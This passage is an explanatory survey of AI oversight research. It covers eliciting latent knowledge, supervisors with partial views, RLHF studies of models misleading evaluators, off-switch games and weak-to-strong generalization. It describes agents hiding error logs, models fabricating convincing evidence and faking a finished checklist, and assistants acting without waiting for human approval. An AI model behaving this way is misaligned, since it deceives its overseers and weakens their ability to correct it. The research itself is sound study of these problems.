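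The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
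- The **human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever a person would be right. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator's output is that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator's is that it is still there.

The human simulator is the copying learner from the table. As the derivation above shows, it fits the training labels better than the direct translator does if the labellers make mistakes that it can predict. But removing every mistake only produces a tie. If the supervisor of the 1,000 tasks sets aside the 150 she can't judge, her other 850 labels are all correct, and copying her and reporting the truth both match all of them. The labels then can't determine which rule the network learns, so the result depends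 on its design and training method.

### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work however the predictor reasoned. They proposed a series of methods and rejected each when they could describe a plausible case in which it would fail. Such a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method might still work in practice.

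A trusted person could produce better labels by secretly operating the vault, fooling other people, and labelling the cases herself. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would then give wrong answers on these cases during training. Christiano and colleagues say that true labels for cases where observers are fooled would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. But a reporter could imitate an ideal viewer, who considers every trick a person could think of. It would fit all the new labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

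Training could favor a direct translator over a human simulator by penalizing complex reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to match the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the translation may get longer as the predictor gets larger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be the simpler of the two.

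**Consistent answers.** A human simulator's answers can be correlated in suspicious ways. Suppose the vault's plans share some harmless-looking feature, and plans with this feature tamper with the camera 49% of the time and really stop the robber 1% of the time. The predictor has learned these rates, but a person thinks both outcomes are equally rare. The diamond will look safe in about half of the cases, and each time the person will consider the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time, but almost never both together. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with no such pattern. Developers could penalize the suspicious correlation, but Christiano and colleagues think a bad reporter could learn to fake the right correlations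 without too much extra work.

### How many wrong labels are too many?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the problem earlier, saw mistakes in the labels as a central obstacle. In his view, the best possible predictor of a person's labels will always include a model of that person. Christiano and colleagues think bad labels are easier to handle than the tie between answering honestly and predicting the person's labels, because a method that favours honesty when the labels are perfect should still work when there are a few errors.

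The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose that training minimizes the number of mismatched labels plus $\lambda$ times a penalty $C$ for some undesirable property, such as complexity. The truthful rule wins if the number of systematic errors $m$ satisfies

$$m < \lambda\,\big(C_{\text{copy}} - C_{\text{truth}}\big).$$

Some label errors are tolerable if the penalty $C$ is higher for the copying rule than for the truthful rule. Otherwise, even perfect labels won't lead training to select the truthful rule. The counterexamples above all concern whether this difference in penalty exists.

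Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to keep $m$ small. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong. Another AI could point out how the person might be mistaken. Developers could also recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers in disputed cases. If an honest reporter needed only 10,000 training examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable. That standard is much stricter than 150 in 1,000, but people could meet it by labelling only cases they are sure of.

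Christiano and colleagues advised that a developer who had to act at once should train many reporters, with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan if even one of them reports tampering. A reporter that goes wrong in unfamiliar cases will most likely do so by answering as a person would, so even a single report of tampering should be taken seriously. The approach needs only one reporter to detect each problem. They expected it to help with the vault, but not with models capable enough to plan internally.

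### Progress since 2021

The report expressed optimism about making significant progress within a year. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

One prizewinning idea was to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly. In one example, a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching could notice. A human simulator then switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well, while a direct translator gives much the same answer as before. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. A small change inside such a predictor, such as adding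 the word "not", can represent a large change in the world, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

In November 2022 Christiano proposed a different approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers would first use cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond, which is usually that the diamond is still there. For each new plan, they would then test whether the same reason explains the video. They would not need labels for cases of tampering, or a translation of everything the predictor knows. However, a video with a harmless but unusual cause could also fail this test, and the method needs an exact definition of a "reason" for a network's output. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues had called reasons perhaps their most exciting direction, but said they couldn't yet define them.

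*MechELK* (Park et al., 2026) uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations, to look for latent knowledge in existing language models. When the model's output was wrong or evasive, the method identified the latent knowledge 78.3% of the time. This is good evidence that current models contain correct information that they don't report, and that researchers can often extract it. But the researchers needed to know the right answers to calculate that percentage. In the vault, no person can tell whether the diamond is there, so nobody could check in the same way whether the method had found what the model knows or only what a person would believe.

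## What does an agent learn from a supervisor who sees only part of its work?

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to judge videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp on video, so the evaluators gave it positive feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this example to show how feedback can reward the wrong behaviour when evaluators are mistaken about what happened.

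A learner that can predict such mistakes gains by copying them. Lang and colleagues worked out what kinds of behaviour this leads to and how much of the supervisor's real preferences developers could still recover from her feedback.

### Comparing what seems to have happened

In their model, the supervisor compares two episodes and picks the one she prefers. If she sees everything, she prefers episode $s$ to episode $s'$ with probability

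$$P(s \succ s') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s) - G(s'))\big),$$

where $G$ is the return, $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better episode. With enough comparisons, developers can work out $G$ up to an added constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

Now suppose that she sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, while the agent sees the whole episode. She has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, which is the probability she gives to each episode that could lie behind observation $o$, and she compares the average returns under that belief. A developer who assumes that she saw everything will then learn the apparent return,

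$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

The supervisor's overestimation error $E^+$ on an episode is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, and her underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, a policy increases both its apparent return and the supervisor's average overestimation. In overjustification, a policy reduces her average underestimation but lowers the true return, so the agent gives up too much true return to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

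They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever training on apparent returns leads to the wrong policy. The main step is short. For any policy $\pi$, the average apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ minus the average true return $J$ equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

If the trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, the left-hand side is larger for the trained policy. So either its overestimation must be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation must be lower, which is overjustification. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

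### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software while the supervisor sees only a log file. The agent first installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. If it tries, it can log errors normally or add a short command that discards them. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the installation fails and the agent has discarded the errors, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped.

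The drivers are worth 1, and a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. A log that mentions only the drivers is therefore worth 1 if the agent stopped there and −5 if it hid a failure. If the supervisor assigns probability $q$ to a hidden failure, she values the log at $1 - 6q$.

| After installing the drivers | True return (50% chance of success) | Apparent return ($q$ = 50%) | True return (10% chance of success) | Apparent return ($q$ = 90%) |
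|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has an even chance of success, training on apparent returns selects the policy that hides errors, although logging them is better. This is deceptive inflation, and the supervisor overestimates the return by 1.5 on average. When the chance of success is only 10% and the supervisor is very suspicious, the best policy is to stop. But stopping looks like a hidden failure to the supervisor, so training leads to overjustification, selecting a policy that attempts the installation and leaves any errors visible, even though the attempt fails nine times out of ten.

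An honestly logged failure looks worth −4, so hiding failures looks better whenever $1 - 6q > -4$, which means $q < 5/6$. A more suspicious supervisor would therefore fix the first case, but not the second. There, trying CUDA and hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a better one. Stopping is the best policy when the chance of success is below one in three, but training won't select it, however suspicious the supervisor is.

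These results assume that the supervisor's belief stays the same while the agent's behaviour changes. If she knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, she would treat every log that mentions only the drivers as a failure when the agent hides errors, and apparent and true returns would agree on average. Lang and colleagues consider such a supervisor unrealistic. Still, the model leaves out the possibility that a supervisor who sometimes investigates what happened could become more accurate over time.

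Too much trust also causes problems. In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add a package called NumPy. The default log records only errors for this step, so if no error appears, either NumPy is installed or the agent never tried. If the installation has an even chance of succeeding and the supervisor is 90% confident that no error means success, training selects an agent that skips NumPy. If she is only 10% confident, training selects an agent that produces a long log she would rather not read. In simulations, the agent switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

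### What the feedback can still reveal

Part of the problem is that standard training treats the supervisor's judgement of what she believes happened as a judgement of what did happen. Lang and colleagues asked how much developers could learn if they knew exactly what she saw and what she would believe, and the answer depends on which episodes she can't tell apart.

In the NumPy example, her feedback is enough. Suppose that silence makes her think there is a 50% chance that NumPy is installed, and that she values the silent log at 3.5 compared with doing nothing. Two other logs show the value of Python: a failed NumPy installation is worth −1 without Python and 0 with it, so Python is worth 1. The silent log must then be an even mixture of 1, for stopping after Python, and some unknown value $v$ for installing both:

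$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}v = 3.5, \qquad v = 6.$$

Installing both is worth 6, so NumPy is worth 5. The developer can work this out even though the supervisor never knew when NumPy was installed.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the supervisor's feedback reveals only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. If she considers them equally likely, her feedback is equally consistent with a value of 10 for each and with values of 30 for success with error messages switched off and −10 for success with normal logging. A developer who happened to learn the second pair of values would train the agent to switch off error messages, even with a perfect model of the supervisor.

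The general result is that the feedback determines the return up to an added constant and any element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}.$$

The first set, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the supervisor's belief, whatever she observes. The second, $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, contains the changes that could come from altering the rewards of individual states. If zero is the only change in both sets, no ambiguity remains.

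Lang and colleagues tested training with a correct model of a simulated supervisor in four settings, two for each example. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four. Training with the correct model chose the right policy in three, but in one of the CUDA settings it still chose a policy that hid errors. In the other CUDA setting, it chose the best policy even though the feedback was ambiguous, which they attributed to luck.

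Real developers would have only an approximate model of the supervisor. Small errors in that model cause only small errors in the learned return if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return, but if it does, a return that fits the feedback perfectly can produce a worse policy than standard training. Developers could instead reduce the ambiguity, for instance by showing the supervisor more or by waiting for the outcome before asking for her feedback.

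### Modelling what the supervisor notices

Nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that might lie behind a log with thousands of lines. Lang and Forré therefore assume that evaluators think about a limited number of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Each episode $\xi$ has true feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, and an evaluator who observes $o$ believes in feature strengths $\epsilon(o)$. If $R$ lists how much she values each feature, then

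$$\text{true return} = \lambda(\xi) \cdot R, \qquad \text{her rating} = \epsilon(o) \cdot R.$$

A developer who knows $\epsilon$ can attribute each rating to the features the evaluator thought were there. For the robot hand, the positive feedback would count in favour of grasping the ball, which the evaluators thought they had seen.

An agent can learn what a supervisor values even if nobody corrects her mistakes. Suppose she gives a valid program 2 points and subtracts 10 for a security flaw, but rates one valid program at 2 because she misses its flaw. If she notices no flaws in any of the programs, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes flaws, and a reward function that favours flaws would fit the ratings equally well. Adding one valid program with an obvious flaw, which she rates at −8, shows that a flaw subtracts 10 points and that the first program is really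 worth −8 too.

Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator complete when her ratings leave no ambiguity about the true return. This holds if the features of every possible episode are a weighted combination of the features she believed she saw in the examples. She can misjudge some examples, but together they must reveal how she values everything that affects the return.

The developer also has to know which flaws the evaluator will miss, and a developer who knew that might not need her ratings of those programs. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with a broader model that "covers" the true one. The broader model must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that her real way of thinking could produce, but it need not describe how she thinks. A complete covering model leads to the correct return. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one,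 so making it flexible enough to cover her thinking can prevent it from being complete.

They suggest building a covering model from a large pretrained AI model, whose internal features might translate into human concepts. Like the reporter in the diamond vault, this approach depends on connecting an AI's concepts to a person's. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it is unknown whether any existing model could do this.

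### Tests with people and language models

Deceptive inflation has the best experimental support. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) mostly studied ordinary, imperfect rewards, though it also found that training on a perfect reward made answers more correct but barely more convincing. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

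For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

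| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of problems. It doesn't come from less effort by the evaluators either, since they used their full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

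The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so the students had to rely more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, even though it failed the student's first test.

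The programming reward had a known gap, since it ignored all but two tests. The results for questions are stronger evidence because those rewards came from human judgements. But these evaluators could see the whole passage or program and only lacked time. The study therefore tests the broader prediction that training exploits whatever the supervisor fails to notice, not the effect of hiding information from the supervisor.

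The researchers also tried to catch wrong programs by examining the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than chance on the models in this study, though it was based on one that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Lang and Forré cite two other experiments from 2024, both with simulated supervisors who actually lacked information. In one, a language model secretly altered a file to make a checklist look finished. In the other, the supervisor couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

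A more recent experiment replaced the human with a language model. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a small model learned by reinforcement learning to persuade a larger one, using evidence from trials at London's Central Criminal Court between 1674 and 1913. The small model was only allowed to select from the evidence provided, which made fabrication easy to identify. Training significantly increased its use of misleading strategies, especially when the larger model was harder to persuade.

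This differs from the CUDA example, where the supervisor suspected one particular trick, and enough suspicion made honest logging the better choice by reducing the reward from that trick. A listener who is merely hard to persuade may resist honest and dishonest arguments equally, so a model rewarded only for success would have more reason to try dishonest ones. The experiment rewards persuasion directly, so it shows what that reward encourages, not how often ordinary training leads to the same behaviour.

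### An assistant with the same goals

In all these cases, the agent gains by looking good. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that incentive. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what she values. Each may also see facts that the other doesn't.

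An assistant that receives the same reward as the human can lose its reason to hide errors. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a remote computer where logging is initially off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives them both a reward of 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it would give −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, which gives 0.5 on average, so the best assistant switches logging on.

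An assistant that shares the human's goals may still have reason to remove information. Suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions and there are two, only one of which works with her other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can't send her a message. If it shows both, she picks the right one half the time, but if it deletes the incompatible one from the list, she always does. This is a simpler version of an example from Emmons and colleagues, which has ten versions. They call the deletion observation interference, because another action would have had the same effect on the computer while giving her a more informative observation.

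Whether she ends up with less information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it deletes incompatible versions, she can learn something from the short list that she couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the human and the assistant both act optimally, they never need interference that leaves her less informed, once her knowledge of how the assistant behaves is taken into account. The assistant also doesn't need to delete anything if it can talk to her freely or has no private information. In practice, though, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

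A human who makes mistakes can give the assistant another reason to interfere. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so she expects it to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses each setting with probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$, which means she makes more mistakes when the values are close. Her average reward is then about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary:

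$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1 \cdot e^{1}}{e^{1}+1} + \frac{7 \cdot e^{7}}{e^{7}+1}\right) \approx 3.86, \qquad \frac{4 \cdot e^{4}}{e^{4}+1} \approx 3.93.$$

These examples show that missing information is hard for a supervisor to interpret, because it isn't proof of bad goals. But they concern the best possible behaviour in small games, and they don't show that interference is common or that any existing training method produces an assistant that shares a person's goals.

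### Better information and less deference

The same difference in information affects whether an assistant lets a human stop it. In the original off-switch game (2017), an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human's decision. If it shares her goals and she is rational and knows everything it knows, it never loses anything by waiting. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues gave each side facts that the other lacks and found that the assistant's best policy may then be to act without waiting.

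Giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In one example, the assistant has code for deleting files on the human's computer. The code is type A or type B, and only the assistant knows which. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human can see the version number. All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0.

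| Operating system | Running code A | Running code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait and for her to allow the code only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. If she sees the full number and the assistant still always waits, the best she can do is allow the code on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 7/6. They can do better if the assistant runs code A immediately and waits only with code B, while she blocks the code on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two. Then the only combination that doesn't run is code B on version 1.0, which has a payoff of -5, and the average rises to 4/3.

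Her extra information made it possible to block exactly the worst case, but only if the assistant stopped asking about code A. The result doesn't depend on her realizing that a request means code B, because a human who ignores what the assistant's waiting implies would make the same choices here, and the assistant's best response would be the same.

The average reward went up in this example, so it doesn't show that better-informed humans are worse off. In other games information increases deference, so the example also doesn't show that information usually reduces it. Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, a rational human, a shared reward and no penalty for asking her. The assistant in their game never resists being switched off to pursue goals of its own, so the game doesn't cover the usual worry about off switches.

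Garber and colleagues still think it could matter that the assistant no longer defers to the human, because a reward function may leave out part of what people want. If running code A had a harmful effect that the table omits, the human would no longer have a chance to prevent it. An assistant that can first tell her everything it has observed can always wait for her decision without lowering the expected payoff. This isn't guaranteed when it can tell her only part of what it knows, and they construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message makes it wait less often.

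## Can a learner become better than the weak supervisor it learns from?

A learner that can predict its supervisor's mistakes gets the lowest training loss by copying them. But a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often copies only some of the mistakes and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced an experiment to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model takes the place of the person, and a large one takes the place of the more capable system:

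1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune the large model on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, meaning the best result the student could be expected to reach.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

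$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

In one image experiment, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 41.5%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

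| Task | What the student predicts | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Yes-or-no answers about ethics, common sense, science and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when supervisor and student are close in size |
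| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which of two replies a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Nearly every student did better than its supervisor, but the results were weakest in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers use human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless the methods improve.

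Doing better than the supervisor also doesn't prove that the supervision helped. The models' pretraining data included many chess games, and some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning.

One way to avoid wrong labels is to have people label only what they are sure of. The blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes the hope that a model could learn the concept of truth from questions people can answer and apply it to questions they can't. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the full range of puzzles, but on hard ones they did no better than before fine-tuning. Results were more encouraging on the language tasks, where large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

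### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language tasks by rewarding the student for trusting its own judgement. Let $f_w(x)$ be the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. With their auxiliary confidence loss, the student's training target is

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x).$$

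For the largest students, the weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.6 and the student leans towards no. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.75, the target probability of yes is $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, so training makes the student more confident in its disagreement.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly worsened results for smaller students, whose own predictions were presumably less reliable. The method also requires knowing roughly how often the answer should be yes, which was easy here because the researchers had balanced the datasets.

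No single method worked on all three tasks. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each of which labelled examples for the next, helped in chess. In reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Later researchers also found it hard to close the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that, in earlier work, models trained on weak labels still performed worse than models trained on correct ones. It proposes learning which weak labels to trust.

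In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have partly fitted their methods to the test. Tests on other datasets are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

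One of the agents' methods estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based on the supervisor's confidence and on whether the strong model's prediction matches the label. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with that prediction. On the original dataset, its PGR was 0.78. When Wen and colleagues used it to train a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. They attribute this to the larger model's initial predictions, which, at least as they had measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. Like the confidence loss, the method needs a student whose predictions already contain some information about the right answer.

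### What the student inherits

Theorists have proposed several explanations of how a student can improve on its labels. The explanation that best connects the results is that the student learns the label errors it can represent and does not learn the rest.

Suppose that training minimizes squared error and that the student can learn any weighted sum of a fixed list of features. The true function $f$ is one such sum. The supervisor's labels are $f + e$, where $e$ is its error. This error has two parts, $e = e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}}$, where $e_{\text{in}}$ is a weighted sum of the student's features and $e_{\text{out}}$ is uncorrelated with all of them. With enough data, the student learns the closest function it can represent, which is $f + e_{\text{in}}$. Its error is therefore

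$$\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2.$$

For example, a supervisor might score long reports too highly, and also score reports too highly in the morning and too low in the afternoon. A student that sees a report's length but not the time of day will learn the bias towards long reports, while the morning and afternoon errors cancel out.

The student's gain, $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$, is also the misfit, the amount by which it still disagrees with its labels after training. Charikar and colleagues proved this in 2024, and other researchers have since extended the result to more kinds of loss. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, write the general form as

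$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \varepsilon).$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is needed because a student can also disagree with its labels by learning badly. Earlier proofs required the student's possible functions to form a convex set, which is usually not true of deep classification networks. Xu and colleagues removed that requirement. They also showed that, if the process is repeated with many different weak teachers, $\varepsilon$ is zero when each student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. In one of their examples, a form of linear regression, making the student larger is enough to meet this condition. Their analysis also favours students that make confident predictions, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

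If the student inherits only some errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with errors of either 3 or 6. This can happen if the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels, and the supervisor's error is made up of two parts, 4 and 1. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is $2 + 1 = 3$. If it filters out the smaller part, its error is $2 + 4 = 6$, which is more than the supervisor's 5.

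Developers can't always tell these cases apart without correct labels. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors give the same labels but the correct labels differ. In one, the student's error is 1 higher than the first supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. A small number of correct labels can settle the question, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are to choose between, not on the size of the student. These results cover squared error and students that respond linearly to their labels, so they don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

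### Too many weak labels

A student can also learn its supervisor's errors by training for too long. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall before the student had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

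*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that limiting the number of labels can protect a student from its teacher's errors, as stopping training early does. In the paper's first model, teacher and student are linear models of the same size, and both train until they fit their data exactly. If there are at least as many weak labels as parameters, the student reproduces the teacher, including its errors. With fewer labels, many solutions fit, and the student learns the smallest one, which leaves out part of what the teacher learned. The student does better than the teacher if the missing part contains more noise than signal, and this happens only with an intermediate number of labels.

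In Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, the student has more features than the teacher. The scarcer resource, labels or features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. More labels help when features are scarcer, but adding too many eliminates the gain when labels are scarcer. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

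*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains how a student can learn to use a feature that its supervisor can't. A photograph of a dog may show its face, its tail or both, and the tail is harder to learn. In a simplified version of this problem, the weak model can use only faces, so its labels for photographs that show only a tail are no better than coin flips. Its labels are usually right when both are visible, and the student can learn what a tail looks like from those photographs. It can then classify the tail-only photographs correctly, despite their unreliable labels. This requires enough photographs that show both. In experiments, the student's error rose back to nearly the weak model's level when it was trained until it fitted every label.

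### The same averaging as with privileged information

A student with a privileged teacher also averages over the parts of the teacher's behavior that it can't fit. In the lighthouse corridor, this averaging lost the teacher's information about where the goal was, so the student wandered. With a weak supervisor, averaging can remove some of the supervisor's errors instead.

A stronger learner can fit more, so on this account it should copy more of the supervisor's errors. It can avoid this only if its fitting is limited, for example by few labels or early stopping, or if prior knowledge makes the truth easier to learn than the errors. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that prior knowledge helps. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

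The comparison fails when the supervisor sees less than the student. In most of these experiments, both read the same text, and the supervisor is only less capable. An agent may be able to predict the mistakes of a person who reads only its final report much more easily than those of a small language model.

A side experiment by Burns and colleagues comes close to this situation. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features, while the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor and copied many of its errors. When the researchers instead trained the student on equally accurate labels with random errors, it became much more accurate than those labels.

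In another experiment, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Both experiments are artificial, but they suggest weak-to-strong generalization largely disappears when the learner can easily predict its supervisor's verdicts.

### A weak critic instead of a weak labeller

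A weak supervisor might do better by giving advice that the learner can interpret for itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticizes a strong model's answers, for instance by pointing out that an answer ignores a condition. The critic doesn't need to know the right answer.

The critique then serves as privileged information in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is the strong model with the critique in its prompt. After each round, the updated model writes new answers and the critic comments on them.

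Before any training, the researchers tested whether critiques help a strong model revise its answers. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on following instructions, from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions, and from 71.7% to 75.0% on competition mathematics, which amounts to two more correct answers out of 60 problems.

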